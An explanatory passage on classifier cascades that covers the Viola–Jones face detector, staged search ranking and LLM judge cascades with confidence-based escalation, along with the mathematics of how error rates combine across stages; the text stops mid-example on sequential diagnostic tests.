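# Classifier cascades in face detection and web search ranking as precedents for judge cascades

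## What a classifier cascade is

A classifier cascade is a sequence of classifiers, usually ordered from least to most computation, in which each one examines only the cases that the earlier ones passed along. A classifier is any procedure that sorts cases into classes, such as face and non-face. Engineers build cascades when they have a great many cases, only a few need close attention, and the test they trust most takes too much computation to run on every case. A faster test settles the easy cases first, so the slower one runs only on the rest.

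A stage is one classifier in the sequence together with its rule for passing cases on. The term "cascade" became common in computer vision after 2001, when Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector fast enough for live video. Web search engines also work in stages, for much the same reason. More recently, researchers have arranged language models in stages to grade the outputs of other language models.

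### Three settings

A face detector of the Viola–Jones type decides whether the pixels in a small square window of an image form a face, and repeats the decision for overlapping windows at every position and size. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones count about 50,000 combinations of position and size in a typical image, of which at most a few dozen contain faces. At 15 images a second, that makes 750,000 decisions a second. The standard test set that Viola and Jones (2004) used in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* has 507 labelled faces among some 75 million windows, or one face for every 148,000 windows. A detector that spent equal effort on every window would spend nearly all of it on walls, sky and clothing. Because faces are so rare, even a small error rate also produces many false detections. According to lecture slides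 from Georgia Tech, a one-megapixel image has roughly a million candidate locations, so a detector must wrongly accept fewer than one non-face in a million to average less than one false face per image.

A web search engine has a similar imbalance on a larger scale. Its index may hold billions of pages, and the user will look at perhaps ten. The most careful way to judge a page is to run a large model over the query and the page's text together. If this took one millisecond per page, a single machine would need more than eleven days to judge a billion pages for one query. So the engine starts with a much faster method, such as looking up which pages contain the query's words, and applies the large model only to a short list.

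The third setting is grading AI outputs. Developers who want to know which of two language models gives better answers may have too many answers for people to compare. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a million pairs. The usual substitute for human graders is an LLM judge, a language model that receives a question and two answers and returns a preference between them. Other LLM judges grade a single answer. When the paper was written, the common choice of judge was GPT-4, then among the strongest and most expensive models available. A judge cascade first gives each pair to a small, cheap model and passes only some of the pairs to a stronger model or a human reviewer.

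Judge cascades differ from the other two kinds in that they can't discard any inputs, because every answer pair needs a verdict. Face detection and web search cascades can discard most of their inputs because faces and relevant pages are rare. A judge cascade instead depends on the difficult pairs, those the first judge is likely to get wrong, being a small enough share of the total.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

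Most classifiers first compute a score for how strongly a case resembles the class of interest, then compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, 1998) describes a neural network trained to find faces, which gives each window a score between −1 and 1. A score above zero normally counts as a face. At a threshold of 1 the detector reports no faces at all, and lowering the threshold increases both correct and false detections.

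A classifier's detection rate is the share of actual positives (here, real faces) that it keeps. People who work on search call this recall. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier keeps. The following table uses invented numbers for an image with 50,000 windows, of which 20 contain faces.

| Threshold | Faces kept (of 20) | Non-faces kept (of 49,980) | Detection rate | False positive rate |
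|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 50 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 19 | 500 | 95% | 1% |
| Low | 20 | 24,990 | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row, the classifier keeps 519 windows, of which 500 are false positives. When the class of interest is this rare, even a false positive rate of one per cent is too high for the classifier's output to serve as the final answer.

Each row of the table is a point on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Moving the threshold through its whole range traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve through these points. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier along its curve, so a higher detection rate always comes with a higher false positive rate. Raising the detection rate at the same false positive rate takes a classifier with a better curve, which usually requires more computation.

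A classifier set as in the bottom row is useless as a face detector on its own, since it lets half of all non-faces through. It is valuable as the first stage of a cascade because it loses no faces and halves the work for the next stage. Viola and Jones call such a classifier a "pre-filter", and their own first stage works at about this point on its curve. A fast classifier with few errors overall may well be impossible to build, but they only needed one that almost never misses a face, which turned out to be easy to build.

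The second stage of a cascade receives only the cases that the first let through, so its detection rate and false positive rate are conditional rates, measured on those cases. They are harder than typical cases because the first stage has already rejected easy non-faces such as plain walls, and what remains includes patterns of light and shade that happen to look like eyes and cheeks. Viola and Jones found that later stages have worse ROC curves for this reason. At the same detection rate, a deeper stage lets through a larger share of the non-faces it receives.

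### How a case leaves a stage

Systems that people call cascades differ in what a stage is allowed to settle by itself. Three rules are in common use.

In face detection, each stage of a cascade has a rejection threshold. A window that scores above the threshold moves on to the next stage. A window that scores below it is discarded without being examined by any later stage, which is called early rejection. For example, the first stage might make a couple of brightness comparisons to check for the dark band of a pair of eyes above paler cheeks. It would reject a window that covers a patch of brick wall, which lacks this pattern. A window on a striped curtain might pass that test by accident and fail the next one. Any stage can reject a window, but a window is accepted as a face only if it passes every stage, and the Viola–Jones detector has 38 of them.

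Running every stage on a face is wasteful, but faces are so rare that this adds little to the total computation. Viola and Jones report that the average window in a large test set went through fewer than two stages. The main risk is that an early stage will reject a face, because rejection is final and even a perfect classifier at stage 38 could not recover it.

A search engine must return something for every query in a predictable time, so a stage sorts its documents by score and passes on the top k, where k is a number the engineers choose, instead of using a fixed pass mark. The documents passed on are called the candidate set, and the model that reorders them, which requires more computation, is called a re-ranker. Suppose someone searches for a wasp sting treatment, and the best page uses the word "insect" instead of "wasp". The first stage counts matching words and ranks the page 640th.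 If k is 1,000, the page reaches the re-ranker, which takes meaning into account and moves it to second place. If k is 500, the re-ranker never receives the page and can't move it up, however good the re-ranker is.

Under this rule, whether a document advances depends on its competitors. The score that ranked 640th might have ranked 40th on an obscure query with few matching pages, or 4,000th on a popular one. The threshold is in effect the score of the k-th document, so it changes with each query while the number of documents passed on stays the same. In face detection, the threshold is fixed and the number of windows passed on varies, so a cluttered photograph sends more windows to the later stages than a photograph of a clear sky.

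**Accept when confident, otherwise escalate.** Most judge cascades work like this. The judge returns a verdict and also a confidence, an estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right. Jung and colleagues write the judge's verdict on a case x as f(x), its confidence as c(x), a number between 0 and 1, and the threshold as λ. The rule for one judge is then

- if c(x) ≥ λ, accept f(x);
- if c(x) < λ, give no verdict.

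In a cascade, each judge has its own confidence threshold λ, and a case without a verdict goes to the next judge, which is called escalation. Suppose a cheap judge compares two summaries and prefers the first with a confidence of 0.62, below its threshold of 0.80. The cascade discards that preference and sends the pair to a stronger judge, which prefers the second summary with a confidence of 0.93. If the stronger judge's threshold is 0.85, the second summary wins. If the cheap judge's confidence had been 0.90, the first summary would have won and the pair would not have gone to the stronger judge.

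For some cases, no judge in the sequence may reach its confidence threshold. The cascade designed by Jung and colleagues abstains on these cases, though one could equally send them to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that receive a verdict. Raising the thresholds should make the accepted verdicts more reliable, but it leaves more cases without a verdict. A judge cascade therefore trades reliability against coverage, while a face detector trades false alarms against missed faces.

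A face detector is confident when a window's face score is either extremely low (a "no") or extremely high (a "yes"), so confidence is different from the score itself. The detector lets a window out early only on a confident "no". A judge cascade has to let out both verdicts early because neither is rare. If the first answer is better in about half of the pairs, a cascade that could settle only the other half early would still send about half of all pairs to the expensive judge. Letting both verdicts out early means that an overconfident cheap judge can make final mistakes in either direction.

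The rules and fields match only loosely. A developer who wants to catch dangerous answers among millions of harmless ones has a problem much closer to face detection than to comparing summaries. A cheap model can scan every answer and flag suspicious ones for a stronger model or a person. This judge cascade uses the reject-or-pass rule, so an answer that the cheap model fails to flag is never checked again.

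### Cascades before 2001

Sorting cases roughly before examining them carefully is an old idea in machine vision. Lubomir Bourdev and Jonathan Brandt, who designed a later face detector, trace such schemes back to the 1970s. The military backed much of the early work on finding rare objects in large images. This work, called automatic target recognition, involved searching infrared and radar images for tanks, trucks or ships. Bhanu's 1986 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition*, describes the usual sequence, in which a detection step marks the areas likely to contain a target and later steps separate the candidate object from its background, measure its features and classify it.

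In *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993), Dudgeon and Lacoss explain that treating detection as nothing more than recognition of a specific target tends to require prohibitive amounts of processing. Designers therefore put a simple detection stage first, meant to eliminate most of the sensor data without eliminating any targets. Later algorithms need more computation per item but handle fewer items. Dudgeon and Lacoss also note that the simple first stage often needs the most computing power of all, because it has to search all the data.

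Rowley and his colleagues applied a two-stage cascade to face detection. Their accurate system ran two neural networks on every window, and took about 383 seconds on a workstation of the time to process an image of 320 by 240 pixels, which has 246,766 windows. To speed it up, they trained another network to detect faces even when they were off-centre by up to five pixels in any direction. This network could therefore move across the image in steps of ten pixels instead of one, which cuts the number of positions by a factor of about a hundred. It produced many false detections, so they used its output only as a list of candidates. The two original networks then searched the small area around each candidate, and the system reported a face only if both detected it.

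The time fell to about 7.2 seconds. Part of that gain came from a separate shortcut, skipping places that overlapped a face already found. The faster system was about as accurate as their most conservative earlier configuration, which found about 78 per cent of the faces in the main test set. Their preferred configuration found 86 per cent. They called the speed work preliminary.

Yali Amit and Donald Geman proposed a related scheme in 1999, in which unusual combinations of simple image features would trigger a more complex detector, so that the full process would run at only some locations. Viola and Jones point out that this scheme still had to evaluate some feature detector at every location to find the combinations. They argue that their own first tests took so little computation that this grouping step was unnecessary. They also consider the prescreening network of Rowley and his colleagues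 similar to the cascade, and describe their own system as extending that two-stage approach to 38 stages.

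## The Viola–Jones face detector

Viola and Jones presented their 38-stage face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) and described a slightly revised version in more detail in a 2004 paper. Every stage is a weighted vote among simple brightness comparisons, trained by the same procedure. An early stage has only a few comparisons, and a late one may have a couple of hundred.

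According to a survey by Zhang and Zhang of Microsoft Research (2010), this detector made face detection practical for digital cameras and photo software. In 2011 the same conference gave Viola and Jones its Longuet-Higgins Prize, for the paper from ten years earlier with the most impact on the field.

### Rectangle features and the integral image

Viola and Jones used features rather than the 576 raw pixels of a 24-by-24 window, largely because features are faster. Each feature is a single number computed from the window. The simplest kind is the difference between the summed pixel brightness of two equal-sized rectangles, placed side by side or one above the other. Three-rectangle features compare a middle rectangle with the two on either side of it, so they respond to stripes. Four-rectangle features compare the diagonal pairs in a two-by-two block.

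The rectangles can have many sizes and positions, which gives about 160,000 features in one small window. Wang (2014), in *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm*, rebuilt the detector and counted 162,336 features from five basic patterns. The features are crude and respond only to horizontal, vertical and diagonal edges and bars. Viola and Jones accepted this because each feature takes little computation.

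Adding up the pixels of a large rectangle one by one would be slow, and the detector needs such sums for tens of thousands of windows per image. Viola and Jones therefore first compute a table that they call the integral image. Its entry at position (x, y) is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left, including the pixel at (x, y) itself:

ii(x, y) = Σ i(x′, y′), over all x′ ≤ x and y′ ≤ y

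Here i(x′, y′) is the brightness of one pixel. A single pass over the image fills the table, with the help of a running sum s:

s(x, y) = s(x, y − 1) + i(x, y)

ii(x, y) = ii(x − 1, y) + s(x, y)

The left half of the following table is a tiny image with invented brightness values, and the right half is its integral image.

| Brightness | | | Integral image | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
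| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 21 |

The four pixels in the bottom right corner add up to 2 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 10. The integral image gives the same result, starting from 21, the sum of the whole image. Subtracting 6 removes the top row, and subtracting 7 removes the left column. This subtracts the top left pixel twice, so its value of 2 has to be added back: 21 − 6 − 7 + 2 = 10.

With the same method, the sum of the pixels in any rectangle takes four array references (look-ups in the table), regardless of the rectangle's size. Adjacent rectangles share corners, so a two-rectangle feature needs only six references, a three-rectangle feature eight and a four-rectangle feature nine.

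The detector also doesn't have to resize the image. Most earlier detectors looked for faces of one fixed size, so to find larger faces they shrank the image repeatedly and searched every copy. On a 700 MHz Pentium III, making the copies for a 384-by-288 image took about 0.05 seconds. Viola and Jones instead enlarge the features by a factor of 1.25 at each step, and a large feature takes no more computation than a small one. Their detector searches the whole image in about 0.067 seconds on the same processor, not much longer than making the copies alone.

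Viola and Jones adjust every window to a standard contrast to reduce the effect of lighting. This requires the variance of the window's pixels, which is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. A second integral image, made from the squared pixels, provides the sum of the squares. The detector then rescales the feature values, which is much faster than rescaling every pixel.

### Choosing the features with AdaBoost

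Computing all 160,000 features for every window would still take far too long. Viola and Jones guessed that a very small number would be enough and used AdaBoost to find them. AdaBoost, a learning algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1995, combines many poor classifiers into a good one.

Viola and Jones allow each of these poor, or "weak", classifiers to use only one feature. The weak classifier compares the feature's value f(x) in window x with a threshold θ:

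h(x) = 1 if p·f(x) < p·θ, and 0 otherwise

A result of 1 is a vote for "face". The number p is either +1 or −1 and determines which side of the threshold counts as a face. Since each weak classifier uses a single feature, choosing the best weak classifier also means choosing a feature.

Each training window has a weight. AdaBoost starts by dividing half of the total weight equally among the faces and the other half equally among the non-faces. It then repeats the following round, adding one feature each time.

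1. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. For every feature, find the threshold and direction with the lowest weighted error, which is the total weight of the windows that the weak classifier gets wrong. Keep the feature with the lowest error of all, and call this error ε.
3. Multiply the weight of every correctly classified window by β = ε / (1 − ε). Leave the other weights alone.
4. Give the new weak classifier a vote of size α = log(1/β).

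If the best feature has an error of 0.2, then β is 0.25, and the total weight of the correctly classified windows falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The misclassified windows keep their total weight of 0.2. The two groups always end up with equal weight, so the chosen weak classifier does no better than chance on the reweighted windows. The next round has to find a classifier that does better on the windows this one got wrong.

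After T rounds, the combined classifier accepts a window if the weak classifiers voting for "face" have at least half of the total vote:

α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x) ≥ ½ (α₁ + … + α_T)

A weak classifier with an error of 0.2 has a voting weight of 1.39, compared with 0.41 for one with an error of 0.4. Viola and Jones report errors of 0.1 to 0.3 for features chosen early and 0.4 to 0.5 for those chosen later, when the remaining windows are harder.

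With 20,000 training windows and 160,000 features, step 2 has to search 3.2 billion possible weak classifiers. To keep this manageable, the program sorts the windows by each feature's value and finds the best threshold in one pass through the sorted list. The weights already contain all the information AdaBoost needs about earlier rounds, so it doesn't have to re-evaluate the features it has chosen. Viola and Jones estimate that choosing 200 features takes about 10¹¹ operations. Testing each candidate together with all the features chosen so far would take about 10¹⁶.

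The first feature that AdaBoost chose compares the eye region with the upper cheeks, which are usually brighter. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

A single classifier with 200 features found 95 per cent of the faces in a test, with one false positive for every 14,084 non-faces. At that rate, an image with 50,000 windows would produce three or four false positives, and Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million. The classifier also took 0.7 seconds per image. Adding features would have made it more accurate but slower.

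### Lowering the threshold to make a stage

Requiring half of the total vote is meant to keep total errors low, but it doesn't prioritize avoiding missed faces over avoiding false positives. A cascade stage needs that priority because later stages never see what it rejects. Viola and Jones therefore lower the threshold until the stage keeps almost every face, and accept more false positives.

For example, suppose a stage has two features with errors of 0.2 and 0.3. Their votes are 1.39 and 0.85, and half of the total is 1.12. At this threshold, a window passes exactly when the stronger feature votes for it, so the weaker feature has no influence. If the threshold is lowered to 0.8, the stage rejects only windows that fail both tests.

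The detector's first stage has two features. With its threshold lowered, it kept all the faces in a validation set (labelled examples not used to choose the features) and rejected about 50 per cent of the non-faces. It takes about 60 processor instructions per window. Comparing the window with even a simple face template would take at least 20 times as many operations.

Viola and Jones acknowledge they don't know whether AdaBoost's theoretical guarantees still hold after they move the threshold. In their work on asymmetric AdaBoost, they changed the learning algorithm itself so that it penalizes a missed face more than a false positive.

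The second stage has ten features and rejects 80 per cent of non-faces, again with almost no loss of faces. If the 80 per cent refers to the windows that reach this stage, only a tenth of all non-faces remain after the first twelve features. The next two stages have 25 features each, the three after that have 50 each, and the last 31 vary in size. The whole cascade has 38 stages and 6,060 features, so the last 31 stages average nearly 190 features each. On the test set, the cascade evaluated an average of only eight features per window. The 2001 version had nearly the same total, 6,061, but only one feature in its first stage.

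### Training each stage on the mistakes of the earlier ones

Building a cascade requires choosing the number of stages, the number of features in each stage and the rejection thresholds. Ideally, these choices would minimize the computation needed to reach a given accuracy, but Viola and Jones call this "a tremendously difficult problem" and used a simpler procedure instead.

The designer first chooses three numbers: the highest conditional false positive rate allowed for a stage, f, the lowest conditional detection rate allowed for a stage, d, and a target false positive rate for the whole cascade. Training starts with a set of faces and a set of non-faces and repeats these steps:

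1. Add a feature to the current stage and train the stage with AdaBoost.
2. Lower the stage's threshold until the cascade's detection rate on the validation set is at least d times what it was before this stage.
3. Measure the cascade's false positive rate with this threshold. If it is more than f times what it was before this stage, return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, the stage is finished. If the cascade has reached its overall target, stop. If not, discard all the non-faces in the training set, run the cascade so far on images without faces, and use the windows it wrongly accepts as the non-faces for the next stage.

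Wang set f to 0.5 and d to 0.995, so each stage must keep at least 99.5 per cent of the faces it receives but may let through up to half of the non-faces. The overall false positive rate is still very low, because the conditional rates of successive stages multiply.

Viola and Jones took shortcuts in building the detector, guiding the choice of size for the first seven stages by hand and adding 25 features at a time in later stages to avoid testing the cascade after each one. Training still took weeks on one workstation, until they spread the work over several processors and cut it to about a day. They say that the exact number and size of the stages are not critical. Zhang and Zhang put more weight on the manual choices. Because thresholds that are too strict miss faces and ones that are too lenient slow the detector, they were not surprised that a good detector could take months of fine-tuning.

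Replacing the non-faces in step 4 matters most for what the late stages learn. Viola and Jones trained every stage on the same 4,916 faces, which they took from web pages and labelled by hand. For non-faces, they had 9,500 images without any faces, containing about 350 million windows. They could not train on all of these at once, and put the practical limit for a single large classifier at between 10,000 and 100,000 non-faces. A handful of features can reject most of the windows in a random sample of this size, so those windows would teach a large classifier very little.

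In a cascade, the non-faces that the finished stages wrongly accept are useful examples for training the next stage. If those stages accept one non-face in 10,000, running them over all 350 million windows produces about 35,000 false positives. Viola and Jones used at most 6,000 such false positives to train the next stage. AdaBoost never had to process more than about 11,000 windows at a time, yet the late stages were trained on the hardest cases among hundreds of millions.

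The supply of hard cases shrinks as the cascade improves. At one false positive in 100,000, the same images would give only 3,500 windows, so a deeper cascade needs more images as well as more features. In Wang's implementation, each stage needed 2,000 new false positives, half for training and half for validation, and the program had to search more and more windows to find them. Wang gives this search as a main reason that training 31 stages took about 24 hours on an eight-core machine. The non-faces he shows from stages 21 to 28 look increasingly like real faces. He also limited the size of each stage. If a stage reached its limit without meeting its targets, he lowered its threshold until it kept 99 per cent of the faces and left the remaining non-faces to the next stage.

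Earlier face detectors were also trained on their own mistakes. Rowley and colleagues, who adapted the method from Sung and Poggio's detector, began with 1,000 random images as non-faces. They ran the partly trained network on photographs of scenery, added up to 250 of its false detections to the training set, and trained the network further. A typical run selected about 8,000 non-faces from 146 million windows. Their network had to learn from a growing set of easy and hard examples. Viola and Jones instead leave the finished stages unchanged and train a new classifier on only the hard examples.

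The late stages therefore depend on the early ones. A stage trained only on face-like patterns has no examples of plain brick walls in its training data, so there is no reason to expect it to reject one. It is trained to correct the mistakes of one particular cascade and would probably make a poor face detector by itself.

Each stage also ignores the scores that earlier stages gave the window. Zhang and Zhang mention the argument that training the stages separately adds some nonlinearity and might improve the result. But they report that later researchers did better by reusing the earlier scores, as the soft cascade also does.

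### One classifier with 200 features, or ten with 20

Dividing a classifier into stages might make it less accurate, since each decision to reject uses only some of the features. Viola and Jones tested this by comparing two small detectors, a single classifier that computed 200 features for every window and a cascade of ten stages with 20 features each.

The first stage of the cascade trained on 5,000 faces and 10,000 randomly chosen non-faces. Each of the nine later stages trained on the same faces and 5,000 false positives from the stage before it. The single classifier trained on the examples from all the stages combined, including 55,000 non-faces if every later stage had its full 5,000.

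The two detectors had almost the same ROC curves, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster. Ten times was about the most possible, because every window has to go through the first stage, which has 20 features, a tenth of the total. Since the speedup came so close to this limit, the first stage must have rejected most windows.

Both detectors had the same number of features and learned from the same examples, so the difference in speed comes from early rejection. If anything, the comparison favors the single classifier, because it learned from hard examples that the cascade had found. Viola and Jones remark that it might otherwise have been difficult to choose good non-faces for it. But the experiment was small. They didn't train a single classifier with 6,060 features to compare with the full detector, which would hardly have been practical. The result is good evidence that early rejection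 reduces accuracy only slightly over ten stages, but weaker evidence that this holds over the full detector's 38 stages.

### Accuracy and speed on the MIT+CMU test set

Viola and Jones tested the full detector on the standard MIT+CMU set, which has 130 images containing 507 faces and 75 million windows. Rowley and his colleagues had used the same images. The detector usually accepts several overlapping windows around the same face, so a final step merges them into one detection.

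The following table gives the share of faces found at different numbers of false detections by a single cascade, a vote among three cascades, and the detectors of Rowley and colleagues.

| False detections | Viola and Jones, one cascade | Viola and Jones, vote of three | Rowley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| 31 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| 50 | 91.4% | 92.1% | – |
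| 65 | 92.0% | 93.1% | – |
| 95 | 92.9% | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| 422 | 94.1% | – | 89.9% |

Ten false detections amount to one in 7.5 million windows. At that rate, the single cascade misses almost a quarter of the faces. Allowing 50 false detections raises the detection rate to 91.4 per cent, but allowing more adds little. Going from 167 to 422 false detections adds only 0.2 percentage points, or about one face.

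The curve flattens because early stages reject some faces. To find more faces, Viola and Jones lower the threshold of the last stage. Once that stage accepts everything, it has no effect, so they remove it and start lowering the threshold of the stage before it. Neither step recovers a face that an earlier stage has rejected, so the detection rate cannot exceed that of the remaining stages, however many false detections one tolerates.

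The detector was about as accurate as its best predecessors. Rowley and his colleagues' detector found more faces than the Viola–Jones detector at ten false detections and fewer at the other counts in the table, though its figures come from several versions of the system and don't form a single ROC curve. A detector by Schneiderman and Kanade found 94.4 per cent of the faces with 65 false detections, compared with 92.0 per cent for the single cascade.

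The large improvement was in speed. Viola and Jones report that their detector was about 15 times faster than that of Rowley and colleagues and about 600 times faster than that of Schneiderman and Kanade. Their detector also ran at two images a second on a handheld computer whose processor had no floating-point hardware.

However, these speeds and the detection rates in the table come from different settings. Viola and Jones (2001) measured the detection rates with a window that moved in steps of one pixel at the smallest scale. The time of 0.067 seconds per image comes from a coarser search, with steps of 1.5 pixels and a slightly larger minimum face size. On the test set, the coarser search covers 18.9 million windows, about a quarter as many as the finer one. They describe the loss of accuracy from the larger steps as slight. The factor of 15 is relative to the fastest system that Rowley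 and his colleagues had built, a two-stage system that found fewer faces than their versions in the table.

### Why a vote among three detectors helped only a little

Viola and Jones trained three cascades with different initial non-face examples, slightly different weights for false positives and missed faces, and slightly different rules for when to add features. They kept a detection only if at least two of the three cascades agreed on it.

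Voting among the three cascades raised the detection rate over the single cascade by five percentage points at ten false detections and by 0.7 points at 50. At 167, the single cascade was slightly ahead. Viola and Jones call the overall improvement modest and attribute this to correlated errors among the three cascades. They add in the 2001 paper that the improvement would have been greater if the detectors had been more independent.

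If three detectors each found 91.4 per cent of the faces with 50 false detections, and their errors were independent, at least two of them would agree on about 98 per cent of the faces and almost never on a false one. The actual vote found 92.1 per cent with 50 false detections. The three cascades evidently had trouble with many of the same windows, as one would expect, since they used the same kind of features and the same learning algorithm.

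Rowley and colleagues had also combined detectors. Their networks started from different random weights and trained on the scenery in a different order, and they rarely made the same false detections. Accepting a face only when two networks detected it removed most of the false detections, but it also lost faces that only one network had found. The strictest version of this rule, the conservative configuration, found about 78 per cent of the faces. Accepting a face from either network raised the detection rate to 90.3 per cent but produced many more false detections. They also trained another neural network to decide between the detectors, and it did about as well as the simple rules, sometimes slightly better.

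### Rotated, backlit and covered faces

Viola and Jones also describe which faces their detector tends to miss. Its training faces were upright and looked roughly towards the camera. They estimate from informal observation that it can detect faces tilted sideways by up to about 15 degrees or turned towards profile by up to about 45 degrees, but becomes unreliable beyond those angles.

The detector also sometimes fails when strong light from behind leaves a dark face against a bright background. A different contrast adjustment, which ignores extreme pixel values, improved the results in such images. But it would have greatly increased the computation, because the necessary numbers can't be computed efficiently from the integral image. Zhang and Zhang likewise list extreme lighting as a weakness of rectangle features, even after the usual contrast adjustment.

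The detector usually fails if something covers the eyes, while a covered mouth makes much less difference. This fits the first two features AdaBoost chose, which both compare the eyes with brighter skin nearby. If sunglasses or a hand removes that contrast, a very early stage may reject the face.

The networks of Rowley and colleagues had a similar weakness, although they worked on pixels rather than rectangle features. When the researchers replaced small parts of the test faces with random noise, the error rose most when the noise covered the eyes, followed by the nose and then the mouth. Many of the frontal faces their system missed belonged to people whose glasses reflected light into the camera, which made the eyes unusually bright. Combining detectors of different designs may therefore give less protection than hoped if they all rely on the same part of the face.

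To detect tilted faces, Wang runs the same cascade on the original image and on copies rotated clockwise and anticlockwise, then merges the detections. This makes the detector somewhat less sensitive to tilt, but it has to search three images instead of one.

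## How errors combine across stages

Each of the 38 stages in the Viola–Jones face detector can wrongly reject a face or let a non-face through. How these errors combine depends on which cases can leave the cascade early. When each stage can only reject a case or pass it on, as in Viola–Jones, the stages' detection rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. In a judge cascade where each judge settles the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest, the overall error rate is instead an average of the judges' error rates on the cases they settle, weighted by how many each settles.

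### Reject or pass: rates multiply

Suppose 1,000 faces enter a cascade. The first stage keeps 990 of them, and the second keeps 980 of those 990. Together they keep 98 per cent. Multiplying the two stages' rates gives the same result, because the 990 cancels: 990/1,000 × 980/990 = 980/1,000. The same cancelling works for any number of stages, and for non-faces as well as faces. Viola and Jones therefore write the detection rate D and the false positive rate F of a cascade with K stages as

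D = d₁ · d₂ · … · d_K

F = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_K

Here dᵢ and fᵢ are the conditional rates of stage i, measured on the faces and non-faces that reach it.

In Viola and Jones's example, ten stages each have a detection rate of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.30. The cascade then keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the faces and 0.30¹⁰, or about six in a million, of the non-faces. The 99 per cent detection rate, which they concede may sound daunting for a single stage, is much easier to reach when the stage may also let through three in ten non-faces.

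The two products behave so differently because the detection rates are close to 1 and the false positive rates are not. Small losses roughly add up, so ten stages that each miss 1 per cent of faces together miss 9.6 per cent. An eleventh stage of the same kind would lose about one more face in a hundred but remove 70 per cent of the remaining false positives. For this reason, Saberian and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Boosting Algorithms for Detector Cascade Learning*, treat the false positive rate as less critical than the detection rate. A designer can always lower the false positive rate by adding stages, though this takes more computation.

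Small losses at each stage become serious in a long cascade. If each of 38 stages keeps 99 per cent of the faces that reach it, the whole cascade keeps only 68 per cent. The following table shows the rates each stage needs for the whole cascade to keep 90 per cent of faces and one non-face in a million, assuming all stages have equal rates.

| Number of stages | Detection rate needed per stage | False positive rate allowed per stage |
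|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 98.95% | 25% |
| 20 | 99.47% | 50% |
| 38 | 99.72% | 70% |

With 38 stages, each stage may lose only about three in every thousand faces that reach it, but it can let through most of the non-faces. Saberian and Vasconcelos report that a common default is 20 stages, each with a detection rate of 99.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 50 per cent, though they add that these values are not special. This default almost exactly matches the third row. *Training Effective Node Classifiers for Cascade Classification* (2013) keeps the 20 stages and the 50 per cent false-positive rate but uses a detection rate of 99.7 per cent per stage, which raises the overall detection rate to about 94 per cent.

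Real stages don't have equal rates. The first two stages of the Viola–Jones detector let through about a tenth of the non-faces, if the second stage's figure is a conditional rate. The whole detector makes 50 false detections in 75 million windows at the setting where it finds 91.4 per cent of the faces. If all 38 stages were in use at that setting and each false detection was a single window, the other 36 stages each let through, on average, about 72 per cent of the non-faces that reached them. This rough estimate fits the finding that later stages have worse ROC curves. Saberian and Vasconcelos warn that a late stage may be unable to meet its target rates, in which case the designer has to rebuild earlier ones.

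### Conditional rates and independence

The products are exact because they use conditional rates, each measured only on what the earlier stages let through. An engineer might instead test every stage separately on the same full set of faces and multiply the results. That gives the right answer only if the stages make independent errors, so that a face missed by one stage is no more or less likely to be missed by another. *Training Effective Node Classifiers* states the two product formulas under this assumption. Viola and Jones don't need it because their rates are conditional.

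Suppose three stages each keep 95 per cent of faces when tested separately, so that each misses 50 out of 1,000. The cascade loses every face that at least one stage misses, so the loss depends on how far the three groups of 50 overlap.

| How the misses overlap | Stage 1, conditional rate | Stage 2, conditional rate | Stage 3, conditional rate | Faces kept by the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 95% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 85% |
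| As chance would have it (independent) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85.7% |
| Completely (identical misses) | 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

In every row, the three conditional rates multiply to the figure on the right. The rates from separate tests are 95 per cent throughout and can't tell the rows apart. In general, if stage i keeps a share aᵢ of all faces, the cascade keeps at most the smallest aᵢ. At worst it loses the sum of all the stages' separate losses:

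1 − [(1 − a₁) + … + (1 − a_K)] ≤ D ≤ min(a₁, …, a_K)

When every stage has a high detection rate, assuming independence gives an overall detection rate near the bottom of this range. An engineer who wrongly makes that assumption will therefore tend to underestimate the overall rate, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

When stages tend to make the same errors, assuming independence overestimates how many faces a cascade misses and can greatly underestimate how many non-faces it accepts. If ten stages each accept 30 per cent of all non-faces and their errors are independent, the cascade accepts about six non-faces in a million. If all ten accept the same non-faces, the cascade accepts 30 per cent, about 50,000 times as many.

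For two stages, one extra term accounts for the overlap. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the share of ill patients who test positive on both of two tests as

a₁a₂ + c

where a₁ and a₂ are now the two tests' detection rates, and c is the covariance, a measure of how far the tests agree beyond chance. It is zero for independent tests and can be no larger than min(a₁, a₂) − a₁a₂. The same form holds for false positives. Two tests that each wrongly flag 30 per cent of healthy people would both flag 9 per cent of them if independent, and up to 21 percentage points more if not.

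Doctors often use tests in sequence, and their records show how large the term can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule called "believe the negative", under which a patient counts as ill only if both tests are positive. This is the reject-or-pass rule with two stages. The review includes data on 1,309 patients with symptoms who twice took a test for traces of blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Ten of the patients had bowel cancer.

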